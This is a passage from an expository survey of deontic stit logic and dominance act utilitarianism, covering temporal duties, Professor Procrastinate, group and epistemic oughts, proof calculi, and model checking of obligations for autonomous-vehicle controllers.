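The overtaking car is a counterexample to the rule in the first row. At m, it ought to see to it that it is in its own lane at the next moment. If it moves out, it is in the oncoming lane at that next moment, and it can't then have a duty to be in its own lane at the same moment.

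The rule in the second row covers an agent that ought to bring A about eventually and does not ensure this now, but will still be able to at the next moment. Suppose a delivery van ought to deliver a parcel. Driving straight to the customer guarantees delivery and is worth 10. If the van takes the motorway instead, it can later turn back and deliver the parcel, which is worth 3, or return to the depot, which is worth 5. Once the van is on the motorway, it ought to return to the depot, although it could still deliver the parcel. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's counterexample has the same structure.

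In both counterexamples the agent acts non-optimally, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add the assumption a\*. This makes the rules valid, but it also makes the inherited duties empty. Take the rule in the third row:

1. α ought to see to it that A holds next, so every optimal action guarantees XA.
2. α's action is optimal, so it guarantees XA.
3. Every history through the next moment belongs to that action, because histories that are still undivided belong to the same action.
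4. So A is true on every history through the next moment.

At that moment A is already settled, so α cannot break the duty and "ought" to see to A only in the sense in which a skidding car ought to collide. The same reasoning applies to the other two valid rules. In the fourth row, α's action guarantees that A happens eventually, and A is not true yet, so at the next moment it is inevitable that A will happen. In the fifth, the action guarantees "A or next B" and rules out A, so it guarantees that B comes next.

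None of the valid rules therefore covers the sick relative, since someone who puts off the visit can still fail to go tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas have one more rule, which does not require the agent to act optimally. If α ought to ensure "A or next B", rules out A now, and can still guarantee B at the next moment, then α ought to ensure B at that moment. α may be able to violate this duty, but the rule holds only in models where, whenever α rules out A and can still guarantee B at the next moment, every optimal action at that moment guarantees B. For an agent that has acted non-optimally, this constraint assumes the rule's conclusion.

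DAU has a more basic difficulty with the example, because it treats the agent's own choice tomorrow as if it were left to chance. Suppose a visit on either day is worth 10 and no visit is worth 0. Going today guarantees 10, while putting it off leaves open histories worth 10 and 0. Going today dominates, so he ought to go today, even though going tomorrow would be just as good. If going tomorrow is worth 12, neither action dominates, and he has no duty to go on either day.

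### Professor Procrastinate

Ethicists debate whether an agent should treat its own future choices this way. In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen traces the debate to an argument in the deontic logic literature that utilitarianism is incoherent.

*On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019) describes a well-known case in which a professor is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. That would be the worst outcome, because nobody would review the book. The question is whether he should accept.

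Possibilists think he should accept, because he can accept and write the review, and that would be the best course of action. Actualists think he should decline, because accepting would in fact lead to the worst outcome.

Actualists still agree that the professor ought to accept and write, since doing both would have the best result. So they have to reject the principle that someone who ought to do A and B ought to do A. Nair uses a logic by Lou Goble to show that this position is consistent. In a simplified version, A is obligatory when what would happen if A were true is better than what would happen if A were false. The professor then ought to accept and write, but also ought not to accept. No course of action satisfies both duties, so this logic is hard to use for a controller.

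Actualism also risks excusing people too easily. In another of Nair's examples, pressing a button would make everyone slightly happier, but I won't press it because I am cruel. My unwillingness clearly doesn't excuse me from pressing it.

DAU supports neither side's conclusion. Nair works through a case with the same structure, about a wedding guest who would misbehave, and his values also fit the professor: 10 for accepting and writing, −5 for accepting and not writing, and 2 for declining. Accepting leaves open histories both better and worse than declining, so neither choice dominates. The professor therefore has no duty to accept and no duty to decline, like the gambler with five dollars. He also has no duty to see to it that he does not both accept and fail to write, which Nair finds hard to believe.

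### Choosing a strategy

Horty responds by evaluating whole series of choices. *Strategic Oughts* (2001), a chapter of his book, defines a strategy as a function that assigns to each moment an action available then. In Nair's simplified version of the resulting ought, we compare strategies by the histories they leave open, and α strategically ought to see to it that A if every optimal strategy guarantees A.

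The professor is guaranteed 10 if he accepts and then writes, −5 if he accepts and then doesn't write, and 2 if he declines. The first strategy dominates the others, so he ought to accept and write, and he also ought to accept, as possibilists hold.

The strategic ought also handles the sick-relative case. If a visit is worth 10 on either day, "go today" and "go tomorrow" are both optimal strategies, and both guarantee a visit. The agent therefore ought to go on one of the two days but may choose which. The strategic ought also suits RSS, because the RSS safety theorem is about a whole series of choices. Researchers have since defined a strategic ought for machine-learned policies.

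But following the strategic ought can be dangerous for an agent that will not carry out the rest of the strategy. If the professor accepts because the best strategy includes accepting, but then does not write, he ends up with −5 when he could have had 2. A car faces the same problem if its planner starts to overtake on the assumption that the car will get back in time, and a human driver then takes over.

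It therefore matters how far ahead a strategy should reach. Horty restricts strategies to a part of the tree that he calls the field of concern. If the field contains only the present moment, the strategic ought is the same as the dominance ought. Nair notes that Horty does not say which field is right for a given problem and so does not settle which of the two oughts should guide action.

Nair suggests an answer based on securitism, a third position in ethics. The field should contain the choices that the agent's present intentions control. If the professor would write the review as long as he now firmly intended to, he ought to accept and write, but if he would put it off whatever he now intends, the field shrinks to the present moment. Possibilists have a broader notion of what he can do. On the definition in PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, he can write the review if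 he would write it given the right intentions from now on, including later ones.

Nair's proposal does not fully reproduce securitism. If the professor's present intentions cannot ensure that he writes the review, securitists conclude that he ought to decline. Horty's logic permits him to decline but does not require it, because accepting still leaves open the history on which he writes the review.

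Horty suggests that actualists may really have a conditional ought in mind. Given that the professor does not write the review, he ought to decline, because accepting is worth −5 and declining is worth 2. But Nair points out that possibilists can accept this conditional ought too. A conditional ought does not become unconditional when its condition comes true, so it does not follow that a professor who will not write the review ought to decline.

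Branching time also makes the actualist's premise hard to state. If the future is open, accepting leaves both histories possible, and the tree contains no fact about which one would follow. *Probabilism* proposes a solution to the debate that allows for an open future. A designer who assigns probability p to the professor writing the review could compare expected values. Accepting is then worth 10p − 5(1 − p), which exceeds 2 if p is above 7/15, or about 47 percent.

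## Obligations that depend on other agents and on what the agent knows

Professor Procrastinate must account for his own later choices. A car must also account for other drivers and for facts that its sensors miss. DAU handles other drivers by sure-thing reasoning, so α does not have to predict what they will do.

### What sure-thing reasoning assumes

This reasoning has three premises:

- If α chose differently, the other agents would still choose as they do.
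- Apart from their simultaneous choices, no independent factor affects the result.
- An action is better if it is at least as good in every background state and better in at least one.

Stit logic's independence constraint requires only that every combination of the agents' choices be possible. This can be true even if agent β would in fact copy agent α, so the constraint doesn't guarantee that other agents would make the same choices if α chose differently.

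Suppose α is about to join a busy road and can first signal, which costs a little time.

| α's action | β makes room | β drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 7 | 3 |
| Do not signal | 8 | 4 |

If β's two responses are background states, not signalling dominates signalling. But if β makes room only when it sees a signal, signalling leads to a value of 7 and not signalling to a value of 4, so following the dominance argument means choosing the worse action.

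The tree rules out this mistake if the modeller gets the timing right. β responds after α signals, so histories that differ only in the response are still undivided when α chooses, and they can't belong to different background states. There is then only one state, where signalling leaves {7, 3} and not signalling leaves {8, 4}. Neither action dominates the other, so DAU no longer gives α the wrong duty, but it doesn't give α a duty to signal either. Coarse time steps can bring the mistake back. If a step lasts one second and drivers respond within half a second, the model treats a response as an independent choice.

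Horty offered the premise about other factors only as a first approximation, because it leaves out chance and the later choices of other agents. Counting nature as an agent accounts for ice on the road, but not for chance events that α itself sets off. If someone tosses a coin only when α bets, there is no result on the histories where α declines. Similarly, the histories where α does not brake hard do not determine whether the tyres would have lost their grip under hard braking.

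The premise that an action is better if it has the better outcome in every state is more controversial. Suppose two cars run the same software and face the same situation, so they always choose alike. Each can hurry into a merge or hold back. An engineer scores each car's progress as 4 if only that car hurries, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both hurry, and 0 if only that car holds back. Hurrying dominates, but because the cars always choose alike, each gets 1 by hurrying and would get 3 by holding back.

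Causal decision theorists would say that α should still hurry, because its choice has no effect on β's. Evidential decision theorists would say that α should hold back, because doing so is evidence that β holds back too. DAU gives the same answer as causal decision theory, since it compares α's actions while keeping β's choice fixed. The engineer can largely avoid this dispute, because writing one program for both cars determines what both do. The engineer should therefore compare 3 with 1.

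DAU avoids this trap in symmetric situations because it gives all agents the same value function. If K′ dominates K, switching either car from K to K′ never lowers the shared value, so two cars that both choose K′ do at least as well as two that both choose K. The trap arises when an engineer gives each car its own value function.

### Two drivers on a one-lane road

Even when agents share values, dominance may not determine what each ought to do. Pigozzi and van der Torre retell a case of Horty's in which two drivers head towards each other on a one-lane road, with no time to communicate. Each can swerve or continue, and there is only one direction to swerve. If exactly one of them swerves, they avoid a collision and the outcome has a value of 1. Otherwise they collide and the value is 0. Neither action dominates the other, so neither driver has a duty to swerve or a duty to continue.

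Horty contrasts this with what he calls the orthodox ought, which compares α's actions given what β actually does. If β continues, α ought to swerve, and if β swerves, α ought to continue. After a collision, α can truthfully say that he ought to have done the other thing. Horty thinks α may regret his choice but does not deserve blame, since either choice could have led to a collision. The orthodox ought suits an accident investigator, but a controller can't follow it because it depends on a choice that β is making at the same moment.

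Two cars running the same deterministic program would always collide here. If each swerved with probability ½, independently of the other, they would avoid a collision half the time. We can add this random choice to the model as another action and rank actions by their lowest expected value across β's possible actions. Swerving and continuing each score 0, because β might do the same. The random choice scores ½ whatever β does, so α ought to choose at random.

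Other extensions of Horty's logic also yield duties where dominance yields none. The maximin rule compares the worst results of two actions. On the clear road, α can wait behind the parked van or pull out to pass it. The worst result of waiting is 4 and the worst result of passing is 0, so α ought to wait. The rule should apply only when neither action dominates the other. Otherwise it would treat a free bet that pays 10 or 5 as no better than a certain 5, since the worst results are equal. Maximin keeps every duty that dominance yields, but it is very cautious. It would oblige McNamara to stay at home and miss his appointment because another driver might kill him on the way.

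A less cautious extension adds probabilities, but only for processes with known odds, such as coin tosses. Suppose a gamble on a fair coin leaves the agent with at least 9 on heads and at least 2 on tails, though the exact values may depend on later events. Its expected value is at least 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5, so the agent ought to take it instead of keeping 5. The extension doesn't help on the clear road, where the odds that β yields aren't given.

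### What a group ought to do

In Horty's framework, as Nair sets it out, each of a group's joint actions is the intersection of one action from each member. Only agents outside the group create background states. The group Γ ought to see to it that A, written ⊙[Γ cstit: A], if every optimal joint action guarantees A.

A well-known case from Donald Regan's 1980 work on utilitarianism shows how a group's duties can differ from those of its members. Two agents, α and β, each have a button, and the value of the outcome depends on who pushes.

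| | β pushes | β does not push |
|---|---|---|
| α pushes | 10 | 0 |
| α does not push | 0 | 6 |

Of the pair's four joint actions, only pushing both buttons is optimal, so the pair ought to see to it that both push. But α's pushing improves the result only if β also pushes, so α has no duty to push, and neither does β. If neither pushes, the pair violates its duty, but neither agent violates a duty of its own. Under the orthodox ought, each agent then does what it ought to do, because pushing alone would reduce the value from 6 to 0.

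Nair discusses a less artificial case by Felix Pinkert with the same structure. Ann and Ben own factories on opposite sides of a river, each with 100 workers, and 100 people downstream live by fishing. Waste from either factory would kill all the fish, and a factory that produces cleanly while the other pollutes goes out of business. So 300 livelihoods survive if both produce cleanly, 200 if both pollute, and 100 if only one does. Ann and Ben as a group ought to produce cleanly. If Ben is going to pollute whatever Ann does, standard act consequentialism implies that Ann ought to pollute too. Horty's logic permits her to pollute but doesn't require it, because it treats Ben's choice as open.

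The parked van example shows that duties don't automatically pass from members to groups either. Since the values are shared, we can use the earlier numbers to work out the duties of β and of the pair.

| Situation | α's duty | β's duty | The pair's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road ahead | none | to yield | α passes and β yields |
| Red light ahead | not to pass | to yield | β yields |
| Cyclist beside the van | not to pass | to yield | α waits and β yields |

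On the clear road, β has an individual duty to do its part, but α does not. At the red light, α ought not to pass, because it has to guard against β driving on. The pair also controls β's choice, and if β yields, passing and waiting are both worth 5, so the pair has no duty to see to it that α doesn't pass.

Still, a group's duties never contradict a member's if everyone has finitely many actions. If an optimal joint action includes an action of α's that is not optimal for α, we can replace that action with an optimal one that dominates it. The new joint action is no worse in any background state, so it is still optimal. It therefore guarantees everything the group ought to see to and everything α ought to see to, which would be impossible if the two conflicted.

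Nair makes a related argument that if one history is better than all others, the members of a group can all do what they ought without ruling it out. Each member's part in that history is optimal, because no other action does as well when the others play their parts. But the members may have other optimal actions, and DAU doesn't require them to choose the actions that belong to the best history.

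On the one-lane road, the pair ought to see to it that exactly one car swerves. An engineer who tests only whether each car meets its individual duties will find no fault with either, even if they collide. The cars need a convention or a message that determines which one swerves. The same problem affects the proposed duty of all cars to see to it that one of them has the right-of-way, because that duty doesn't require any particular car to give way.

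A convention helps only if α can rely on β to follow it. On the clear road, β ought to yield, and given that β yields, α ought to pass. It doesn't follow that α ought to pass, because β might not yield. Pigozzi and van der Torre report a similar example from the logician David Makinson. John owes Peter $1,000, and if John pays, Peter has to give him a receipt. John's debt alone doesn't oblige Peter to give him one, because John might not pay. DAU likewise gives α no unconditional duty to pass. A designer can create one by removing the histories on which β drives on, but α will then have a duty to pull out in front of a driver who might break the rule.

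### The hidden coin

So far α has known everything about its situation except what others would do. Now suppose someone has put a coin on a table and covered it. α can bet on heads, bet on tails, or abstain. A correct bet pays 10, a wrong bet pays 0, and abstaining pays 5.

Under the dominance ought, α ought to bet on heads if the coin lies heads up, because that bet leads to 10 and dominates the other actions, and on tails if it lies tails up. α can't knowingly fulfill either obligation. To express this, we can add an operator K_α, read "α knows that", where K_α A is true if A holds at every moment and history that α cannot distinguish from the actual ones. α ought to bet at both of the moments it cannot tell apart, so it knows that it ought to bet, even though it may lose everything. It does not know which bet it ought to make.

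Whether α has a duty to bet depends on when the other agent places the coin. If that agent put it down at the moment α chose, heads and tails would be two background states. A bet would then be worth 10 if it matched the coin and 0 if it didn't, while abstaining would be worth 5 either way, so α would have no duty to bet. α knows just as little in both versions, but dominance compares actions only across choices that are still open when α acts.

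A car approaching a blind bend may be in the same position. If a fallen tree blocks one of two lanes, the dominance ought requires the car to take the clear lane, even if its sensors can't detect which lane is clear.

### Action types

*Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit 2017) adds kinds of action to the logic. Ordinary stit logic treats betting on heads when heads is up and betting on heads when tails is up as unrelated actions, because they belong to different moments. An action type groups them together. α can knowingly see to it that A if some available type guarantees A at every moment that α can't distinguish from the actual one. Betting on heads doesn't guarantee a win, but abstaining guarantees a payoff of 5. Horty later defined an ought in terms of action types, which solves the problem of the hidden coin.

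Action types suit machines well because a machine's commands are action types. A controller can issue the same braking command on a dry road and on ice without knowing which surface the vehicle is on.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, object to two conditions this approach imposes. The first requires an agent to know the same things on every history through a moment, so the agent can't know which action it is performing. The second requires moments that an agent can't distinguish to offer the same types. They argue that no finite list of axioms can express the second condition, because the formulas have no names for types. They leave open whether adding such names would help.

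The lack of a finite axiomatisation is a drawback for anyone who wants a program to prove what a machine ought to do. The condition itself is not a problem for a controller, which can issue the same commands whenever it receives the same input.

### Objective and subjective oughts

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, instead change how the logic ranks actions. They keep Horty's dominance ought as an objective ought and add a subjective one. The version they developed a year later works as follows:

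1. Take an action K at the moment m. At each moment m′ that α can't distinguish from m, collect the histories that α can't distinguish from those in K. They form K's counterpart at m′.
2. Count K′ as at least as good as K if its counterpart is at least as good at every such moment and in every background state there.
3. α subjectively ought to see to it that A if A holds throughout all the counterparts of every action that is undominated in this ranking.

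This is also sure-thing reasoning, but it covers unknown facts as well as other agents' choices. The table applies it to the coin example and two variants that differ only in the value of abstaining.

| Abstaining pays | Objective duty if heads is up | Subjective duty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | to bet on heads | none |
| 10 | not to bet on tails | to abstain |
| 0 | to bet on heads, and so to win | to bet, but not to win |

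When abstaining pays 10, it guarantees α the highest payment, and α has a subjective but not an objective duty to abstain. When abstaining pays 0, α objectively ought to win but has no subjective duty to, because it can't knowingly win. So neither ought implies the other.

In the last row, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen list abstaining as subjectively optimal alongside the two bets. Abstaining is not subjectively optimal by their definition, because a bet on either side pays 10 in one case and is no worse than abstaining in the other. α therefore has a subjective duty to bet, which is reasonable when it has nothing to lose. Their conclusion that α has no subjective duty to win still holds.

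Subjective duties are easier for a controller to follow than objective ones. If α subjectively ought to see to something, α knows that it has this duty and can knowingly fulfil it.

This approach also has drawbacks. α can know only what its own present action guarantees, so it can know that a light is red, because that is already settled, but not what β is choosing at the same moment. α must also have matching actions available at moments it can't distinguish, much as it must have the same action types available in Horty and Pacuit's approach. An advantage is that a single axiom, ∃K_α A → K_α ∃A, expresses this second condition.

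The proof that the full logic's axioms yield every valid formula is also limited. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give it only for models with two value functions, one for each ought. They admit that using two has no philosophical justification, since the two oughts are supposed to differ in what the agent knows, not in what is good. One value function is enough if the language leaves out the objective ought.

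The choice between these approaches may matter less than the dispute suggests. According to *Doing without action types* (2021), a standard stit logic with knowledge can simulate analyses of ability that rely on action types. This result concerns what agents can knowingly do and leaves open how to rank their actions.

The subjective ordering also does not reflect how likely each possibility is. Suppose α is 99% sure that the coin lies heads up, and abstaining is worth 5. Betting on heads has an expected value of 9.9, but α still has no subjective duty to bet. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) addresses this by representing beliefs as probabilities and defining a further ought in terms of expected utility.

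A subjective ought can also let an agent avoid duties by staying ignorant. If α looks under the cover, it acquires a duty to bet on the side it sees, which it wouldn't have otherwise. Dominance doesn't oblige α to look first, because α could look and still place the wrong bet. Comparing whole strategies favors looking, because looking and then betting on the visible side guarantees 10, while no strategy without looking can guarantee more than 5. An engineer who wants a car to slow down and check a blind bend should therefore evaluate the check and the driving that follows as a single strategy.

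## Deriving obligations by formal proof

So far we have found what one agent ought to do in one model by listing its actions, assigning values to histories and looking for dominance. With a proof system, we can check whether a duty follows from other duties and facts in every model. For example, if a car ought to stop before a line and can stop there only by braking, then it ought to brake, whatever the values are and whatever other drivers can do. But logic alone can't prove that a particular car ought to stop before the line. An engineer has to supply that as a premise or work it out from a model of the car.

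### Axioms for the dominance ought

In *Utilitarian Deontic Logic*, Murakami (2004) gave axioms for the dominance ought and proved them complete, meaning that every formula true in all models is provable from them. The table lists an equivalent set, where [α]A is short for [α cstit: A] and ⊙_αA for ⊙[α cstit: A].

| Axiom | The fact behind it |
|---|---|
| ∀ and [α] each obey S5 | Histories through the same moment form a group, and so do histories in the same action. |
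| ∀A → [α]A | Every action guarantees what is inevitable. |
| (∃[α]A ∧ ∃[β]B) → ∃([α]A ∧ [β]B), and likewise for more agents | Any combination of the agents' actions is possible. |
| ⊙_α(A → B) → (⊙_αA → ⊙_αB) | If all optimal actions guarantee A → B and A, they guarantee B. |
| ∀A → ⊙_αA | Optimal actions contain only histories through the moment. |
| ⊙_αA → ∀⊙_αA | Duties depend on the moment, not on which history occurs. |
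| ⊙_αA → ⊙_α[α]A | An action is optimal as a whole, never in part. |
| ⊙_αA → ¬⊙_α¬A | At least one action is optimal. |

A proof may also use ordinary propositional logic and the rule that if A is a theorem, so is ∀A. For instance, we can now prove that "ought" implies "can" without looking at any model:

1. Suppose ⊙_αp. Then ⊙_α[α]p, because actions are optimal as a whole.
2. Suppose α cannot guarantee p, so ∀¬[α]p. Then ⊙_α¬[α]p, because whatever is inevitable is obligatory.
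3. These two duties conflict, which the last axiom rules out. So α can guarantee p, or ∃[α]p.

The theorem we just proved links a duty to an agent's ability, a link that standard deontic logic cannot express. Murakami concludes that Horty's logic does not differ essentially from standard deontic logic, and that the old paradoxes therefore return. This is true of the ought by itself, since its first and last axioms in the table are those of standard deontic logic with an agent added.

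### Replacing values with marks

None of the axioms refers to values. Lyon and van Berkel say they proved in 2019 that models with values can be replaced by equivalent relational ones. A relational model has a set of histories, a relation for each agent that links histories in the same action, and a mark for each agent on the histories in its optimal actions. Each agent must have at least one optimal action, and its mark must be on either all or none of the histories in an action.

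If every agent has finitely many actions, values can be turned into marks by marking the optimal actions. To turn marks back into values, we give a history the value 1 if every agent's action on it carries that agent's mark, and 0 otherwise. If all the other agents take marked actions, an agent α gets 1 from a marked action and 0 from an unmarked one. If some other agent takes an unmarked action, α gets 0 whatever it does. So every marked action dominates every unmarked one, and no action dominates a marked one.

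These values only reproduce the duties, so they need not measure how good an outcome is. When the cyclists Jade and Kai ride towards each other in Britain, the law requires both to keep left, so Lyon and van Berkel mark those two actions. The construction then gives the value 1 if both keep left and 0 if both keep right, although they avoid a collision either way.

### Ten readings of "ought implies can"

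The theorem above uses a strong sense of "can", in which α must have an action that guarantees the result. In *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, van Berkel and Lyon collect ten readings of "ought implies can" from the philosophical literature. O_αA means that A ought to be the case for α, which does not by itself require α to bring A about.

| If O_αA, then A must be … | Formula |
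|---|---|
| logically possible | ¬O_α¬A |
| actually possible | ∃A |
| within α's ability | ∃[α]A |
| violable | ∃¬A |
| something α can refrain from | ∃[α]¬[α]A |
| open either way (opportunity) | ∃A ∧ ∃¬A |
| within α's ability, and open either way | ∃[α]A ∧ ∃¬A |
| under α's control | ∃[α]A ∧ ∃[α]¬A |
| something that ought to be possible | O_α∃A |
| something that ought to be within α's ability | O_α∃[α]A |

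With cstit, being able to refrain is equivalent to violability, although it sounds more demanding. If A can fail, some action does not guarantee A, and an agent that takes this action automatically sees to it that it does not see to A.

Other differences between the readings would change which duties a car has. The table shows whether the car can have each of three candidate duties under four of the readings. The first duty is to stop at a junction where there may be black ice, the second is to stay below 90 km/h with a speed limiter that never fails, and the third is never to hit the truck ahead. In the third case, as before, the car can drop back, which rules out a collision, or follow closely, which only risks one.

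| Duty | Actually possible | Ability | Violable | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop despite possible ice | yes | no | yes | no |
| Stay below 90 with a limiter | yes | yes | no | no |
| Never hit the truck | yes | yes | yes | no |

The control reading seems the worst choice for safety rules. The car has no action that guarantees a collision, so it would have no duty to avoid one. A subtler problem with the violable reading is that a duty disappears from the list as soon as an engineer makes it impossible to break. Someone who later removes the limiter would not learn from the list that the car has to stay below 90.

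Van Berkel and Lyon do not argue for any one reading of "ought implies can". DAU implies the ability reading, but a designer can't add violability as an axiom, because every tautology is obligatory in DAU and the axiom would imply that tautologies can be false. The designer has to change the definition of ought instead, for example by counting only duties whose content is not inevitable. That version satisfies the reading that combines ability with opportunity.

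### Two robots in a hospital

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, propose that robots perform only actions that we can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. If the program can't determine whether an action is permissible, the robot stops and people take over the reasoning.

They illustrate this with Horty's logic and an imaginary intensive care unit. Robot R₁ looks after a patient on life support who should recover. Robot R₂ looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs an expensive drug. R₁ could end the life support without authorisation so that five other people get organs, and R₂ could delay the drug to save money. There are four candidate ethical codes:

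| Code | Duties | What follows if both robots do their duty |
|---|---|---|
| J | R₁ ought to end life support | R₁ ends life support |
| J\* | as J, and R₂ ought to delay the drug | both harms: the worst outcome |
| O | R₂ ought not to delay the drug | R₂ gives the drug on time |
| O\* | as O, and R₁ ought not to end life support | neither harm: the best outcome |

Further premises link the robots' actions to outcomes. One of them is ([R₁]¬term ∧ [R₂]¬delay) → best, where "term" means that R₁ ends the life support. Bringsjord and colleagues then find that the best outcome is provable under O\* but not under the other three codes.

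"No" means only that there is no proof. Code O contains no rule for R₁, so the best outcome may still occur. Under J, R₁ ends the life support if it does its duty. An engineer can tell these cases apart by also checking whether "term" or "¬term" follows from each code.

The proof for O\* also needs a premise that the robots do what they ought, because an obligation does not imply that anyone meets it. Bringsjord and colleagues call an obligation "stringent" if the robot ought to see to it that it has the obligation, and they assume that robots always meet stringent obligations (⊙_α⊙_αA → [α]A). They regard these as more demanding than ordinary obligations, but in DAU every obligation is stringent, because ⊙_αA implies ∀⊙_αA, which implies ⊙_α⊙_αA.

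The premise therefore amounts to assuming that the robots never violate a duty. Bringsjord and colleagues liken it to the theorem of ordinary modal logic that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. But the premise isn't a theorem of DAU, where a car can pass a van even though it ought to wait. So the proof shows that O\* is the right code for robots that obey their code. It gives no evidence that R₁ and R₂ will obey. Someone would have to establish that from their software.

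Bringsjord and colleagues report running the example on a computer, and they explain how readers can check it with an ordinary first-order theorem prover by treating "ought" and "sees to it that" as functions. They admit that the method does not yet cover situations in which a human has already broken a duty. It would also need a richer logic to handle Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human being, because that rule generalises over all robots, all humans and all kinds of injury.

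According to Lyon and van Berkel, the same three researchers encoded a proof system for Horty's logic in a program called Athena in 2005. It could check proofs, but it had no search procedure guaranteed to stop, and it gave no explanation when a search failed. This is a serious gap in the hospital example, because three of the four answers there are "no".

### Searching backwards for a proof

Proofs from the axioms are easy to check but hard to find. Our proof that "ought" implies "can" used the formula ⊙_α[α]p, which is not part of the formula we wanted to prove, and a program has infinitely many such formulas to try. Lyon and van Berkel use a calculus in which every formula in a proof is part of the formula being proved. The program starts from that formula and works backwards.

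Each line of such a proof is a labelled sequent, in which labels such as x, z and u stand for histories. The left side of the arrow, ⇒, lists facts about these histories, for instance that z and u belong to the same action of α, or that z belongs to one of α's optimal actions. The right side lists labelled formulas, such as u: p. The sequent means that if all the facts on the left hold, at least one formula on the right is true at the history its label stands for.

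Working backwards amounts to trying to build a counterexample in which everything on the right is false. Here is the search for ⊙_αp → ∃[α]p, starting at a history x:

1. For the formula to fail at x, ⊙_αp must be true and ∃[α]p false.
2. α has an optimal action, so add a history z that belongs to one.
3. ∃[α]p is false, so [α]p is false at z.
4. Some history in the same action as z must therefore make p false. Call it u.
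5. Actions are optimal as a whole, so u also belongs to an optimal action.
6. ⊙_αp is true, so p is true at u.

The program has now reached this sequent:

z optimal, u optimal, z and u in the same action ⇒ u: p, u: ¬p, …

Either p or ¬p must be true at u, so the attempt to build a counterexample fails and the sequent holds in every model. Reversing the steps of the search gives a proof of the sequent.

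### When there is no proof

If the search runs out of steps without reaching such a sequent, the histories it has built form a countermodel, which shows why the formula isn't valid.

In Lyon and van Berkel's example, Yara has promised to return Kai's hammer before noon. She can walk there, and walking would get her there on time, but it doesn't follow that she ought to walk. The program's proof search ends with four histories, each in a separate action. Only one of these actions is optimal, and in its history Yara arrives on time without walking, perhaps by bus. If we instead assume that walking is the only way to arrive on time, the program proves that she ought to walk.

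Lyon and van Berkel use the same method to check whether a planned action complies with a set of duties. Suppose, for example, that Yara is thinking of driving. The premises are that she ought to arrive before noon and that she can walk or drive. The program looks for a proof that she ought not to drive, finds none, and so classifies driving as compliant.

This test is too lenient for a machine whose premises may be incomplete. The premises here don't establish whether driving gets Yara there on time. If the road is closed and nobody has entered that fact, the program still permits driving, and a robot using this test would set off. Bringsjord and colleagues' standard is stricter because it requires a proof that the action is permissible. No such proof exists here, since driving is forbidden in some models of the premises, so a robot built to their standard would stop and ask.

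The calculus can also detect duties that can't be met together. Suppose Yara has also promised to collect a parcel and can't keep both promises. The program then derives a contradiction. Because DAU does not allow moral dilemmas, the contradiction shows that at least one premise is false, and a person has to decide which promise takes priority.

### Which questions a program can settle

A backward search can go on forever. For example, ∃[α]p ∨ ∃[β]q is false in a model with a single history where neither p nor q is true, but a naive search never finds that model. It adds a history to make [α]p false, then another to make [β]q false at the new history, and so on. Lyon and van Berkel have the program compare each new history with the earlier ones it came from. If a new history has the same formulas and marks as an earlier one, the program stops extending that branch and uses the earlier history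 in its place. They prove that the search then always stops, with either a proof or a finite countermodel.

The procedure works for any finite number of agents, with or without a limit on how many actions each has, and also for stit logic without duties. Murakami's completeness proof already implied that the dominance ought is decidable, meaning that a program can tell whether any given formula is valid. The proof constructs a finite countermodel for each unprovable formula, so a program could list proofs and finite models side by side until it found a proof of the formula or a countermodel to it, a less direct method than Lyon and van Berkel's search.

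Formal proof may still be slow. In 2008, Philippe Balbiani, Andreas Herzig and Nicolas Troquard studied the computational complexity of deciding stit logic without duties. With one agent the problem is NP-complete, like many scheduling problems that computers often solve in practice. With several agents it is NEXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. Adding duties can't make the problem easier, because the program must still handle formulas without them.

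Bringsjord and colleagues were more optimistic. They estimated that a robot's code and background facts would come to at most four million formulas, and expected provers to be able to handle that many. Worst-case results don't refute this, since practical rulebooks may be far simpler than the hardest cases. But Lyon and van Berkel concede that logical methods may not suit decisions a machine must make quickly. These methods seem better suited to checking a rulebook before anyone installs it. As of 2024, Lyon and van Berkel had not yet built a working prover from their procedure.

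The calculus covers only a single moment, which is a more basic restriction for driving. It has no operators for "next", "always" or "eventually", so it can't express the prohibition on ever making a reckless cut-in or the duty to get back into lane within two steps. It also leaves out knowledge and conditional obligations. Lyon and van Berkel note that nobody knows whether various temporal versions of the logic have a decision procedure. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's program accepts temporal formulas, but only because it checks them in one given model.

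## Checking whether a controller has an obligation

A formal proof shows that a duty follows from certain premises in every model, but an engineer who has built a particular controller usually needs to know only which duties that controller has. Model checking, which automatically tests whether a formula is true in a given model, can determine this. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas published a model-checking algorithm for DAU in 2020. A year later they extended it, implemented it, and tried it on a controller for highway driving.

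The algorithm tests whether a controller has an obligation, not whether it meets that obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treat these as separate jobs. A system designer makes sure that the system has the right obligations, and a control engineer then makes the system meet them. The designer's job must come first because a controller that reliably meets the wrong obligations is no use.

### From an automaton to a tree

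DAU evaluates formulas in a tree of histories, but engineers usually model a controller as an automaton, a finite set of states with transitions between them. A stit automaton has the following parts:

- a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state
- a finite set of actions
- transitions, each of which leads from one state to another by a particular action
- a list of the basic statements that are true in each state
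- a weight for each transition
- an accumulation function, which turns an infinite sequence of weights into a single value.

An action can have several transitions out of the same state, and the action does not determine which one occurs. But two different actions available in a state cannot lead to the same next state.

We build a tree from the automaton by making the initial state the first moment and adding a later moment for each transition out of it. We repeat this from each new moment, without end. Each infinite run of the automaton, called an execution, becomes a history, and its value is the accumulated value of its weights. At each moment, the histories that continue with the same action form one choice cell. The tree is infinite, but a program can check it because the automaton that generates it is finite.

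A small automaton models a car behind a slow truck. If the car pulls out, it can get back behind the truck or stay in the oncoming lane until it crashes.

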